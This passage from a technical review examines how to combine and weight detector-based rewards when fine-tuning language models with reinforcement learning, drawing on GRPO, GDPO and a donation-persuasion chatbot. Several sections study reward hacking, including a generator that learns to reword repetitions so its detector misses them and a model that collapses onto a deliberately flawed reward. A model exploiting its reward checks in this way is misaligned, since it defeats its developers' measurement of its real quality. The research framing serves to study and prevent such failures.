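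Penalties can also add up to more than the positive reward. In *RLNVR* (2025), a method for training on unverified real-world feedback, the first version had separate penalties for echoing the prompt, low diversity, repetition, suspicious patterns and empty responses. Positive rewards were typically between 0.1 and 0.8, while the combined penalties could reach −0.85 or −2.8 (the paper gives both figures). The model ended up echoing its prompt, then its system prompt, then any familiar text, despite the penalty for echoing, because anything more original risked several penalties at once. The remedy was to cut the penalties by 60–75%, and the paper recommends keeping their total below half of a typical positive reward.

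If the algorithm normalises rewards, a penalty that applies equally to every candidate has no effect, however large it is. Penalties do damage when they fall mostly on the more ambitious candidates. A builder can check for this before training by computing the total reward of a few hundred hand-labelled candidates and seeing which score highest.

Small weights are not a reliable protection either. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, worked out what happens when GRPO normalises a sum. Let $R$ be the main reward, $S$ a second score, such as one for brevity, and $\lambda$ its weight. With $\mu_R$ and $\mu_S$ for the group means and $\sigma$ for the standard deviation of the sum $R+\lambda S$ within the group, the advantage is

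$$A=\frac{R-\mu_R}{\sigma}+\frac{\lambda\,(S-\mu_S)}{\sigma}.$$

Suppose every candidate in the group has the same $R$. The first term is then zero, and $\sigma$ shrinks to $\lambda\sigma_S$, where $\sigma_S$ is the standard deviation of $S$. The weight $\lambda$ cancels, leaving an advantage of $(S-\mu_S)/\sigma_S$. A brevity bonus worth a thousandth of a point can therefore produce advantages as large as a correct answer would in another group. This happens often with detector labels, because in many groups all the candidates pass.

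In Li, Lou and colleagues' experiments, adding a length term made length drop rapidly and clearly reduced task performance at every weight they tried.

#### Products

Their solution was to multiply. The reward becomes $R\cdot S$, where

$$S=\frac{1}{1+\alpha\,\ell/\bar\ell},$$

Here $\ell$ is the length of the response, $\bar\ell$ is the average length in its group, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly length affects the reward. A response with $R=0$ gets nothing for being short, and length matters more for better responses. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the resulting model scored 44.0 with an average of 8,760 tokens per answer, while ordinary GRPO scored 41.0 with 12,885.

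Multiplying rewards by $S$ requires them to be zero or more, but Shi and colleagues' table includes a −2 for repetitive candidates. If such a candidate is so long that $S$ is 0.5, its reward rises to −1, so padding a repetitive response improves its score. Adding 2 to every reward, which gives 12, 5, 4 and 0, removes the negative reward. But the size of this shift affects training, because $S$ also scales the added constant.

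Multiplying detector scores also means that if one detector wrongly returns 0, the candidate's reward is 0 however good it is. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) limits this effect when training a reasoning model. A labeller marks each step as useful or as one of four low-value kinds. Each low-value kind contributes a factor of $1-\lambda r$, where $r$ is the share of steps with that label. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, even a response made up entirely of one low-value kind keeps half of its reward for useful steps. Limiting the reduction in this way seems sensible for any detector with a noticeable false-reject rate.

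#### Conditions

The last option is to pay one reward only if the candidate has earned another. *StructReward* (2026), a method for training models that reason about images and text, uses the total

$$0.10\,F+0.25\,C+0.75\,C\,P\,(1+0.15\,K),$$

where $F$ is the format score, $C$ is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, $P$ measures how well the steps match reference steps, and $K$ checks that the last step agrees with the stated answer. A wrong answer with perfect steps earns at most 0.10. A right answer in the correct format earns at least 0.35, even if none of its steps match. If $P$ did not depend on $C$, the wrong answer would earn 0.85 and beat it.

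Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, tested making one reward conditional on another. They trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model to solve mathematics problems in at most 4,000 tokens. Before this training, the model got 55.4% of AIME problems right but exceeded the limit 85.6% of the time. With GRPO and separate rewards for correctness and length, it almost always kept to the limit, but accuracy fell to 50.2%. When only correct answers could earn the length reward, accuracy was 53.3% and 29.2% of responses were too long. When one reward is much easier to earn than another, Liu and colleagues prefer to make the easier one conditional on the harder one rather than reduce its weight.

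Shi and colleagues' ordered table also imposes a condition, since only candidates that pass the defect detectors get the strategy bonus. This works well for defects that make a reply unusable, but less well for length, because a 51-token reply is hardly worse than a 50-token one.

Making a bonus conditional on a detector's label means that the detector's errors can block the bonus. If the inconsistency detector wrongly flags most replies to users who have changed their minds, a good persuasive reply to one of these users will usually get no bonus.

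### Normalising each reward separately

Liu and colleagues also found a more basic problem with applying GRPO to a sum of rewards, which is that different combinations of rewards can produce the same advantages. Suppose the generator writes two responses and two detectors each give every response a 0 or 1, so each response's total is 0, 1 or 2. In each of the three cases below, the second response scores higher than the first.

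| Totals | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −1.41, +1.41 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |

The values are ±0.71 rather than ±1 because Liu and colleagues divide by the sample standard deviation. In GRPO, this division scales every gap between two responses to the same size, so a response that satisfies both detectors gets no more credit than a response that satisfies one, as long as each scores higher than the response it is compared with.

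GDPO instead normalises each reward within the group and then adds the results, so winning on both detectors counts twice as much as winning on one. It then normalises the sums over the whole batch so that the advantages don't grow with the number of rewards.

In a second example from Liu and colleagues, GDPO provides no training signal with equal weights, although they write that it would. Three responses receive 1, 1 and 0 from the first reward and 0, 0 and 1 from the second. All the totals are 1, so GRPO provides no signal either. The two rewards are exact opposites, so their normalised values also add to zero for every response under GDPO. That seems right, since each response satisfied one detector.

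Their main test of GDPO was tool calling. They trained two small Qwen2.5 models on 4,000 examples for 100 steps, with four responses per question. Each response received a format reward of 0 or 1 and a correctness reward from −3 to 3. The correctness reward depended on how well the tool names, parameter names and parameter values matched the reference. The table gives averages over five runs on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a standard benchmark.

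| Model and method | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, before training | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| 1.5B, GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| 1.5B, GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
| 1.5B, GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| 3B, before training | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| 3B, GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| 3B, GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

GDPO did better than GRPO on every measure, but most of the improvement came from training with either method. On the larger model, GDPO led by 1.7 points in accuracy and 0.6 in format. The gap was larger in the mathematics experiment with the conditional length reward, where accuracy on AIME was 57.7% with GDPO and 53.3% with GRPO, and the share of overlong responses was 12.3% with GDPO and 29.2% with GRPO. In a coding test with three rewards, the two models solved about the same number of problems, but the GDPO model produced fewer bugs and fewer overlong responses.

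The 0% in the third row is striking because removing the division does make totals of 0 and 2 produce a larger gap than totals of 0 and 1. The failure is plausibly due to the rewards' different ranges, which are 1 for format and 6 for correctness. When all the responses in a group are equally correct, GRPO's division scales the format difference up to full size. Without the division, the format signal stays small in every group. If so, the GRPO model learned its format through the same effect that makes a small length bonus dangerous.

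When a detector returns only pass or fail, normalising cancels the reward values assigned to those labels, so the only choice left with GDPO is each detector's weight. Suppose one candidate in a group of ten is repetitive, and that candidate and four others contain a strategy. The repetition detector contributes −3 for the repetitive candidate and +0.33 for each of the others. The strategy classifier contributes +1 for each candidate with a strategy and −1 for each one without. Before the final step, the totals are −2 for the repetitive candidate, +1.33 for each non-repetitive candidate with a strategy, and −0.67 for each one without.

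The −3 is useful if the flag is right. If the flag is a false reject, a sound reply gets the −3 instead.

Shi and colleagues' procedure, DialGAIL, largely avoids the problem that GDPO solves, because about 110 responses share one standard deviation. A turn with a large gap between its best and worst candidates keeps that gap. However, candidates from easy turns are also compared with candidates from difficult ones. In a turn where the generator mostly repeats itself, even the best candidate may fall below the conversation's average.

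### Labels, scores and ranks

Most detectors produce a score before a label, and the score could serve as the reward, keeping information that the label loses. Under Shi and colleagues' rule, a candidate with a word overlap of 0.49 passes, while one with 0.50 gets −2, the same as an exact copy. A reward based on the overlap score would distinguish the exact copy from the borderline case.

Unfortunately, using the raw score as a penalty also separates candidates that have nothing wrong with them. In the earlier example, the harmless thank-you overlaps more with the original donation request than the paraphrased request does. Both pass, so they get the same label, but the raw score would penalize the thank-you more than the paraphrased request, which is the actual repetition.

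Normalisation makes this worse. If ten sound replies have contradiction scores between 0.01 and 0.03, the differences are almost certainly noise, but GRPO scales them up to full-sized advantages. With labels, all ten would get the same reward, so there would be no update.

A third option is for the builder to sort the candidates by score and reward them by rank. This ignores the size of the scores, which helps if the detector orders candidates fairly well but is badly *calibrated*, meaning that it isn't right 90% of the time when it gives a score of 90%.

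*Response Enhanced Semi-supervised Dialogue Query Generation* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compares scores and ranks as rewards on a related task. A generator receives a conversation and writes a search query for the next reply. The query's score is its log probability under a similar model that also receives the reply. In a Chinese test on an unfamiliar dataset, the generator's word overlap with reference queries was 66.06 before reinforcement learning, 66.39 after training on scores, and 67.21 after training on ranks.

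Scores did better than ranks only when there were few candidates. Huang and colleagues attribute this to poor calibration, because the scorer was trained on conversations from other domains. The ranks were not very accurate either. Their correlation with a ranking by true quality was 0.41, compared with 0.37 for the generator's own ranking. The gain of about one point came from a scorer that ranked responses only slightly better than the model it trained.

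Ranks also have a drawback, because one reply in each group must come last. The worst of ten good replies is penalized as much as a blatant contradiction that comes last in another group. Ranks therefore work poorly for repetition and inconsistency, which most candidates don't have. They work better for qualities such as naturalness, where some candidates are nearly always better than others.

If a detector is well calibrated, its probability can replace the hard label. With rewards of 2 for a consistent candidate and −2 for an inconsistent one, a candidate with a 30% chance of being inconsistent has an expected reward of $0.7\times2+0.3\times(-2)=0.8$. On average, this gives the same reward as perfect labels would, and the reward no longer jumps when the probability crosses a threshold. Prasad and colleagues' hallucination probes supply rewards in much this form. Noise in the probabilities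 still causes small differences in reward among sound candidates, so it is probably worth setting all probabilities below some small value to zero.

### Rare defects

A candidate can serve as a bad example only if the generator writes it during training. If each candidate independently has a defect with probability $p$, a group of ten has no defective candidates with probability $(1-p)^{10}$.

| Defect rate | Groups of ten without a defective candidate |
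|---|---|
| 9.0% (repetition in Shi and colleagues' final model) | 39% |
| 6.6% (inconsistency) | 51% |
| 1% | 90% |
| 0.1% | 99% |

Defects actually cluster in certain contexts, so the share of groups without one is even higher. At a rate of 1%, a group would need about 300 candidates for a 95% chance of containing at least one defect. No reward value can make up for missing examples, and a run as small as DialGAIL's, with 3,500 generated candidates, would include around 35 examples of a defect that occurs at a rate of 1%, and three or four at 0.1%.

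Most of the few flags at such rates are also wrong. If only 1% of candidates were repetitive, about four in five flags from the repetition detector in the earlier example would be false rejects.

The developers of GLM-4.5 had this problem with language mixing, excessive repetition and formatting mistakes, which often occurred in less than 1% of outputs. Penalising these faults during general training worked but wasted most of the samples. They therefore collected prompts that were highly likely to trigger the faults and trained on them in a separate stage called "pathology RL". *GLM-4.5* gives no figures for how much the faults declined. *GLM-5* lists language disfluencies among the errors that its general reinforcement learning targets, but its section on that training describes no separate stage of this kind.

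For the donation chatbot, the equivalent would be collecting contexts where the generator tends to contradict the user, such as turns just after a refusal. An automatic search for contexts with many flags will also find those where the detector most often flags responses wrongly. For example, requests to hear the donation instructions again could rank near the top for "repetition". Someone therefore has to read a sample of the flagged candidates before the prompts go into training.

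Even a common defect becomes rare if training succeeds. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues demonstrated this on a deliberately tiny problem in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025). A small GPT-2 model completed the phrase "This man is a" with at most two tokens, and a toxicity classifier supplied the reward. With so few possible outputs, they could calculate the exact probability that a completion contained a word from a list of mostly swear words. Standard reinforcement learning reduced this probability quickly at first and then hardly at all, because the model had almost stopped producing the bad completions it needed to learn from.

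RePULSe trains a second model to write low-reward outputs that the generator might plausibly produce. The generator's update then directly lowers the probability of those outputs. In the two-token test, the probability of a bad completion kept falling and ended much lower, with nearly the same average reward. Each step takes roughly twice as much computation.

*Qwen-Scope* (2026) describes a more targeted way to produce the missing examples. Its developers studied endless repetition, in which a model gets stuck in a loop. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activations into separate features, to find features that became much stronger as a loop continued. Amplifying these features made the model repeat itself, so they generated one response in each training group with the features amplified and the rest normally. This guarantees one bad example per group,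 whereas the human response used by Shi and colleagues guarantees a good one.

The developers tested the method on three Qwen3 models, the largest with 30 billion parameters. In all three, repetition fell much faster and substantially further than with ordinary reinforcement learning. They had first tried steering the model towards good responses, but amplifying features didn't produce correct reasoning and could make the text less fluent. This loss of fluency is harmless in an example that the generator learns to avoid.

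They had also considered penalising the repetition features directly, as they had with features for unwanted language switches. They decided against it after finding the same features active in a model that was repeating a question because the user had asked it to.

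## Choosing the reward values on validation data

Shi and colleagues chose their reward values by testing options on validation data, which are conversations kept out of training. Their table gives the chosen values, but they don't say which or how many others they tried, or what measure they used to choose between them. Readers therefore can't tell whether other values would have worked nearly as well.

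### The procedure

Normalisation leaves three numbers to choose: the values of the strategy pass and the plain pass, and the length penalty. Trying three values of each gives 27 settings, and a search could go like this:

1. Split the conversations into a training set, a selection set and a confirmation set. The original generator must not have trained on the last two either.
2. Write down the measure and the rule for choosing before seeing any results. The rule might be the lowest defect rate among settings that keep perplexity within 2% of the original model's.
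3. Train one short run per setting, starting from the same model and using the same conversations.
4. Sample candidates from each trained generator in the selection contexts and score them.
5. Train the best three or four settings again at full length, with new random seeds.
6. Choose one and measure it once on the confirmation set, next to the original model.

### What to select on

Perplexity on held-out human responses is the easiest measure to obtain because it needs no new labels. Comparisons between generators also have little noise, since the test text is the same for all of them. Shi and colleagues may have used perplexity to choose the reward values, since they used it to judge training length. But it measures how well a generator predicts human replies, which is a poor guide to how often its own replies are repetitive. It is also biased toward some reward tables. DialGAIL trains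 on the human response at every turn, so a larger reward for that response will probably lower perplexity whether or not the defects become less frequent.

Mesgar, Simpson and Gurevych (2020), in *Improving Factual Consistency Between a Response and Persona Facts*, published an unusually full record of a search. Their generator had to chat in keeping with a short list of facts about its character. The reward was a weighted sum of four scores: consistency with those facts, similarity to the user's last message, fluency, and the absence of words repeated in a row. They tried 30 sets of weights and scored each on 10% of the training data by F1, here the word overlap between the generator's reply and the human's. They also reported other measures for five of the settings:

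| Reward used | F1 | Perplexity | Repeated words | Replies that follow from a fact | Contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency only | 16.3 | 25.4 | 36.2% | 34.0% | 1.4% |
| Similarity only | 16.1 | 21.4 | 13.4% | 12.2% | 1.4% |
| Fluency only | 12.8 | 4.8 | 12.2% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| No repeated words only | 17.9 | 21.4 | 1.6% | 3.5% | 0.6% |
| All four, chosen weights | 20.8 | 12.4 | 9.6% | 14.1% | 1.3% |

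The last two columns come from the same detector that supplied the consistency reward. Selecting by the share of replies that follow from a fact would pick the generator in the first row, which in one conversation kept saying that it fixed airplanes, whatever the user asked. Selecting by perplexity or by contradictions would pick the fluency-only generator, which almost never mentioned its character. Selecting by F1 avoided both generators, although F1 measures word overlap, which is a crude measure when a message has many good replies.

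#### Why the detector's own pass rate is circular

A generator can raise its pass rate by producing fewer defects or by producing defects that the detector misses. The pass rate can't distinguish between the two. Take the repetition detector from the earlier example, which misses 40% of repetitions and wrongly flags 2.5% of sound candidates. Suppose setting A reduces repetition, while setting B only teaches the generator to reword some of its repetitions:

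| | Original | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetitive candidates | 11.3% | 8.0% | 11.3% |
| Repetitions that the detector misses | 40% | 40% | 70% |
| Pass rate | 91.0% | 92.9% | 94.4% |

A builder who selects by pass rate will choose B, even though it repeats itself as often as the original. Training already pushes the generator towards responses with faults the detector misses, and selecting by pass rate then favours the setting that did this most.

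#### Separate detectors and human ratings

A separate detector helps only if it makes different mistakes. A judge model might catch the reworded repetitions in setting B, but another word-overlap rule with a slightly lower threshold probably would not.

Evaluating models with the same detector used to reward them doesn't always give misleading results. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) trained OpenAI models to refuse unsafe requests without refusing safe ones. They evaluated the results partly with the language-model grader that had supplied the rewards, and acknowledged that this could produce correlated errors. As a check, members of the team labelled replies to 353 other prompts without knowing which model had written them. The grader and the people ranked the three models in the same order on a combined score for safety and usefulness,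 with scores of 94.4, 92.1 and 91.1 from the grader and 97.1, 95.8 and 91.7 from the people. The grader also agreed with hand labels about 94% of the time. However, these models came from three different training methods, and 27 versions of one reward table would be much harder to rank.

Human ratings come closest to what the builder wants, but they are expensive. Shi and colleagues had 50 people talk to each finished chatbot, and doing that for 27 settings would take 1,350 conversations. A cheaper plan is to use automatic measures to narrow the generators to three or four, then have annotators label both flagged and passed candidates from each. Those labels give a corrected defect rate for each generator and would reveal the 70% miss rate in setting B.

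### How many candidates a comparison needs

Suppose 84% of one setting's candidates pass and 86% of another's do. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% significance level, the number of independent candidates needed per setting is

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.84\times0.16+0.86\times0.14)}{0.02^2}\approx 5{,}000.$$

With ten candidates per turn and ten turns per conversation, 5,000 candidates require 50 conversations. But candidates for the same turn aren't independent, because repetition is more likely in some contexts. If the correlation between their labels is 0.2, the requirement rises by a factor of $1+9\times0.2=2.8$, to 14,000 candidates from 140 conversations. Using the same contexts for every setting offsets some of this increase, since a difficult context then affects all the settings.

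In Shi and colleagues' results, 84.4% of the final system's candidates passed the detectors, compared with 85.3% for the version without reinforcement learning. Detecting a gap that small would take about 25,000 independent candidates per system. A third version, also without reinforcement learning, had a pass rate of 83.9%. The two versions without reinforcement learning used the same generator and detectors, and differed only in how they picked a reply from the candidates that passed, which presumably made their conversations go differently. Their pass rates differed by 1.4 points with no change to the generator, so the pass rates are almost no evidence of what reinforcement learning did.

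Picking the best of many settings also inflates the chosen setting's score. Suppose all 27 settings have a true pass rate of 85%, and the builder measures each on 1,000 independent candidates. The standard error is 1.1 points, and the highest of 27 results will on average be about two standard errors too high, so the chosen setting will appear to pass about 87.3% of the time. With 5,000 candidates per setting, the inflation is still about one point. Scoring the chosen setting on the confirmation set removes the inflation, provided that the builder doesn't choose again after seeing the result.

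Trying more candidates doesn't reduce the randomness of training itself. In Mesgar and colleagues' search, weights of 0.50, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.15 gave an F1 of 20.25, while raising the third weight to 0.20 gave 17.64. Such a small change seems unlikely to lower F1 by 2.6 points, so much of the gap is probably luck. The best setting scored 20.75, and two of its neighbours were within 0.4 points of it.

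On the evaluation data, the selected model scored 17.78, compared with 17.06 for the model before reinforcement learning. Some of the drop from 20.75 is probably because picking the best of 30 inflated the validation score. The original model had also trained on all the training data, including the 10% that Mesgar and colleagues used for selection, which likely inflated that score too.

Mu and colleagues reduced the noise by averaging scores over five checkpoints (saved versions of the model) from late in training. This smooths out fluctuations within a run but not differences between runs. Measuring those requires training again with new random seeds.

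### When changing a weight does little

A search over values can also fail because the values barely matter. Liu and colleagues tested this in their mathematics experiment with the 4,000-token limit. They kept the weight of the correctness reward at 1 and varied the weight of the length reward. In half of the runs, every short answer earned the length reward, and in the other half only correct short answers did. Each cell gives accuracy on AIME problems, followed by the share of responses over the limit:

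| Length weight | GRPO, any short answer | GRPO, correct only | GDPO, any short answer | GDPO, correct only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.2%, 2.1% | 53.3%, 29.2% | 53.1%, 0.2% | 57.7%, 12.3% |
| 0.75 | 51.2%, 2.5% | 55.5%, 38.3% | 54.4%, 1.5% | 56.0%, 31.9% |
| 0.5 | 52.1%, 2.3% | 56.5%, 43.8% | 53.8%, 0.8% | 57.7%, 32.1% |
| 0.25 | 53.3%, 4.9% | 56.8%, 51.2% | 54.7%, 3.9% | 57.7%, 32.8% |

When any short answer received the reward, halving the reward's weight hardly changed the share of responses over the length limit, which rose from 2.1% to 2.3% with GRPO and from 0.2% to 0.8% with GDPO. Restricting the reward to correct answers had a far larger effect than any change of weight, and it also made the results more sensitive to the weight. With GRPO, halving the weight then raised the share of overlong responses from 29.2% to 43.8% and accuracy from 53.3% to 56.5%. The effect of the weight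 was still uneven, and with GDPO nearly all of the change came between weights of 1 and 0.75.

With a length weight of 1, GRPO's average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 68.3%, whether any short answer could earn the length reward or only correct answers could. With a weight of 0.25, accuracy was 68.8% when any short answer earned the reward and 70.6% when only correct answers did. A builder would therefore probably do better to compare a few reward structures before searching a fine grid of values.

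Short runs can hide this kind of failure. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics with one reward for correct answers and a deliberately flawed one for negative answers, although only about 5% of the problems had a negative solution. They tried weights from 0.1 to 0.5 for the flawed reward on a 1.7-billion-parameter model. At every weight, the model ended up giving negative answers nearly 100% of the time, and its accuracy fell to 2–3%, compared with 31% when trained on correctness alone. Smaller weights only delayed the collapse, so they would have looked safe in a selection run that stopped early.

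The reward values didn't carry over between models either. With weights of 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for negative answers, a 4-billion-parameter model gave negative answers 4% of the time, while the smaller model gave them 99.9% of the time. A builder who chooses values on a small generator to save money should also check them on the final generator.

Li, Woo and colleagues also make the secondary reward conditional, and they propose a way to decide which reward the others should depend on. They train the model on each reward alone for 300 steps and measure how far it drifts from the original. The reward that causes the least drift becomes the condition, on the theory that large drift is a sign of a shortcut. In all their tests, that reward was correctness. When they added a reward for brevity that depended on correctness, the 4-billion-parameter model solved 58.1% of problems within four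 attempts, compared with 22.0% when they averaged the two rewards and 63.4% when they rewarded correctness alone. Its responses were 44% shorter with the conditional reward than with correctness alone.

For the donation chatbot, this test would take one short run per detector. But it could favor an inaccurate detector that rarely flags anything, because such a detector gives little training signal and so causes little drift.

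### Fitting the values to rankings

Choosing the three reward values by training a generator for every setting takes a lot of compute. Mu and colleagues fitted their reward weights before any reinforcement learning. Their grader estimated the probability that various statements about a reply were true, such as "contains a short apology" or "is judgmental". The total reward was the score from an existing helpfulness model plus a weighted sum of these probabilities, with about 20 terms for each type of request.

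To find the weights, they generated four replies per prompt. For a request that the model should refuse, these were an ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and a reply with the forbidden content. A written policy determined their order. For each pair in which one reply should rank above the other, the fitting procedure minimised

$$\max\big(0,\;1+R_{\text{worse}}-R_{\text{better}}\big),$$

which is zero once the better reply leads by at least 1. The fit took a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per category were enough. They could then count how often the reward put a flawed reply above the ideal one on held-out prompts, and fix problems before paying for a training run.

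They compared the fitted weights with simple hand-set ones that ran from 1 for an ideal reply to −1 for forbidden content. The fitted weights scored 94.1 on combined safety and usefulness, the hand-set weights 93.1, and the hand-set weights multiplied by ten 92.9. These scores are about equal, given standard errors of 0.8 to 0.9. The share of refusals in the ideal style differed much more, at 77% with the fitted weights, 3% with the hand-set weights and 68% with the multiplied ones. Scale mattered here because the weighted sum had to be large enough to offset the helpfulness score.

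The donation chatbot could use the same method. Annotators would rank the candidates for a few hundred contexts, and the builder would fit the reward values to those rankings. It matters that people do the ranking. Mu and colleagues used their own grader, among other filters, to confirm that each generated reply had the intended flaws, so a low error rate on those replies shows that the weights fit the grader's labels but doesn't show that those labels are correct.

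*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) has a similar limitation. It trains a small network to learn a weight for each grading criterion so that the weighted total reproduces a reference ranking. That ranking comes from an official score that already weights hard criteria at 3 and soft ones at 1, so recovering those weights would not show that they were good choices.

A simpler method bases most of the weights on the spread of the scores. *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) gives each reward a weight of one divided by its standard deviation, measured on about 5% of the training data. It then multiplies the weight of the reward for staying on topic by two, the only number that has to be searched for on development data.

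### Weights that change during training

Several recent methods adjust the weights during training. *JudgePanel* (2026) raises a reward's weight quickly when its score is below a target and lowers it slowly when the score is above. *What to Edit Next* (2026), which describes a system that suggests image edits, adjusts its length and diversity weights in a similar way and keeps the other three fixed.

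The target pass rate has to allow for the detector's mistakes. In the earlier example, even a generator that never repeated itself would pass the repetition detector only 97.5% of the time. If the target were 99%, the weight would keep rising even when all the remaining flags were mistakes.

*SAW* (2026) instead weights each reward by its coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) in the current batch. For a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a flag, the coefficient is 1.0 at a pass rate of 50%, 0.31 at 91% and 0.10 at 99%. A detector therefore loses influence as defects become rare. That seems useful, because a larger share of its flags are then wrong.

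In *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested two methods of adjusting reward weights during training, using mathematics problems and rewards for accuracy, brevity and clarity. One method gives more weight to a reward when its gradient, the change it would make to the model, is large and agrees with the other rewards' gradients. With GRPO, this method matched the best fixed weights at 83.6% accuracy while using 650 tokens per answer instead of 831. The weight for brevity soon fell to about 0.2, because the model learned brevity quickly. On two other models, shortening answers always reduced accuracy, and adjusting the weights helped little.

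The other method checks the model on validation data after every step and multiplies all rewards by up to 2 if the model has reached a new best trade-off. This should have almost no effect under GRPO, because normalisation cancels any common multiplier. The mixed results Lu and colleagues report with GRPO may therefore be mostly noise. The method also uses validation results in training, so the builder needs fresh data for the final comparison.

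### When to stop training

Training length is another value to choose. In Shi and colleagues' run, validation perplexity fell until the seventh of the 35 conversations and then rose. By that point, the generator had trained on about 770 responses, and its KL divergence from the original model was 12.59. Even the best improvement was small, from a perplexity of 12.45 for the original generator to 12.38 for the final system.

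The KL figure of 12.59 is probably for whole responses, which averaged about 19 tokens. That would be roughly 0.65 per token. Longer responses would reach 12.59 with much less change per token, so others can't reuse the figure as a threshold.

Perplexity is a reasonable way to detect that the generator is losing fluency, but defects may not be rarest when perplexity is lowest. The best stopping point also varies with the rewards. When Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO, it earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while correctness fell. Correctness then recovered, but began to decline again after about 400 of the 500 steps. With GDPO, correctness was still improving at the end. Comparing the two methods at step 100, when both were near their low point, would have missed most of the difference between them.

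Comparing reward settings at their best checkpoints is therefore fairer than comparing them after a fixed number of steps. Saving a checkpoint after each of 35 conversations for 27 settings gives 945 generators, which makes it more likely that the best score is due to chance. One way to limit this risk is to use perplexity only to pick a checkpoint within each run, then compare the 27 chosen checkpoints by defect rate.

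## What training on detector labels has achieved, compared with filtering

A developer with working detectors can use them to check each response before a user sees it, or to mark unwanted text so that ordinary fine-tuning lowers its probability directly. Both options are simpler than reinforcement learning, so training with rewards is worth the added complexity only if it achieves something they can't.

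### Filtering

A filter samples several candidate replies, discards those the detectors flag, and sends one of the rest. Shi and colleagues' finished chatbot does this with ten candidates per turn. If all ten are flagged, it writes one more reply and sends it unchecked, which happened 0.2% of the time.

Filtering doesn't change the generator, so the generator can't learn to exploit the detectors' errors, and false rejects do little harm. Filtering also changes the output very little. If a share $q$ of candidates passes, discarding the others multiplies the probability of each remaining response by $1/q$, so the KL divergence from the original model is $\log(1/q)$. At the untrained chatbot's pass rate of 85.3%, that is about 0.16. After reinforcement learning, the same generator's divergence was 12.59 at its best checkpoint, roughly 80 times as large. The comparison is loose because pass rates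 vary between contexts, but most of that divergence clearly came from changes other than avoiding flags.

A filter can't remove defects that its detector misses. The repetition detector in the earlier example misses 40% of repetitions, so a filter built on it lowers the repetition rate from 11.3% to 5.0%, and sampling more candidates doesn't lower it further. Training could lower it further if the generator learned to repeat itself less in general. If training halved the generator's repetition rate before filtering and the detector still missed 40% of repetitions, the same filter would lower the rate to 2.4%.

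Filters also fail in contexts where nearly every candidate is bad. If flags were spread evenly over contexts, all ten of the chatbot's candidates would fail about once in 100 million turns. They actually failed about once in 500, so the generator must write almost nothing acceptable in some contexts, and training has the most to offer in those.

Filtering also requires extra computation for as long as the chatbot is in use, because the chatbot writes ten replies and runs the detectors on all of them for every reply it sends. A trained generator that no longer needed the filter would write only one.

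### Unlikelihood training

Ordinary fine-tuning raises the probability $p$ of each token in a good example by minimising $-\log p$. Unlikelihood training adds a second term for tokens that the model should avoid:

$$-\log(1-p).$$

The penalty is 2.3 for an unwanted token with a probability of 0.9 but only 0.01 for one with a probability of 0.01, so it fades as the text becomes unlikely. Minimising $\log p$ instead would keep lowering the token's probability indefinitely, since $\log p$ has no lower limit. The method requires somebody or something to identify the unwanted tokens, but it doesn't need reward values or a group of candidates to compare.

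*Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training* (Li, Roller and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to chatbots. The model wrote a response, and a repetition detector marked every token in any word sequence that had already appeared in the conversation or earlier in the response. In conversations between people playing assigned characters, the share of sequences copied from the conversation fell from 11.3% to 3.5% and repetition within a response fell from 2.1% to 0.2%, while perplexity hardly changed.

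The effect was largest for long answers to questions, where repetition within the answer fell from 61.7% to 5.5%. The rule used to measure repetition was much the same as the one used in training, but people also preferred these answers to the original model's in 150 comparisons. In conversations about Wikipedia articles, penalising only copying from the context cut copying from 44% to 23% but raised repetition within a response from 1.4% to 3.7%.

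To reduce contradictions, Li, Roller and colleagues trained a model with labelled sentence pairs from Dialogue NLI as bad examples. After training, the model gave a neutral reply a higher probability than a contradictory one 78% of the time, up from 18%. With a whole conversation as context, the figure rose from 37% to 70%. These tests use sentences that the model didn't write, so they don't measure how often it contradicts itself in its own replies. Sato and colleagues found that chatbots' contradictions differ from people's, which is a reason to expect a smaller improvement in those replies.

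Shi and colleagues mention unlikelihood training as a way to reduce inconsistency, but they didn't compare their chatbot with a version trained this way.

### The donation chatbot with and without training

The versions compared, with and without reinforcement learning, all started from ARDM, the pair of GPT-2 models trained on 1,017 human conversations. The filter removed flagged candidate replies. A *selector*, trained on one expert's judgments of 1,077 candidates, then picked a persuasive reply from the rest. It agreed with the expert on 79.4% of held-out candidates.

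Each version talked to 50 people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, each of whom took part only once. Afterwards, the participants privately entered how much of their $2 payment they wanted to donate and rated the conversation on five scales from 1 to 5.

| | ARDM alone | Filter | Filter and selector | Filter, selector and training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-repetitiveness | 3.17 | 3.25 | 3.78 | 3.50 |
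| Consistency | 3.95 | 3.84 | 3.98 | 4.17 |
| Fluency | 4.17 | 4.39 | 4.37 | 4.41 |
| Persuasiveness | 2.33 | 2.73 | 2.72 | 2.98 |
| Overall experience | 3.61 | 3.75 | 4.11 | 4.00 |
| Average donation | $0.33 | $0.38 | $0.62 | $0.53 |
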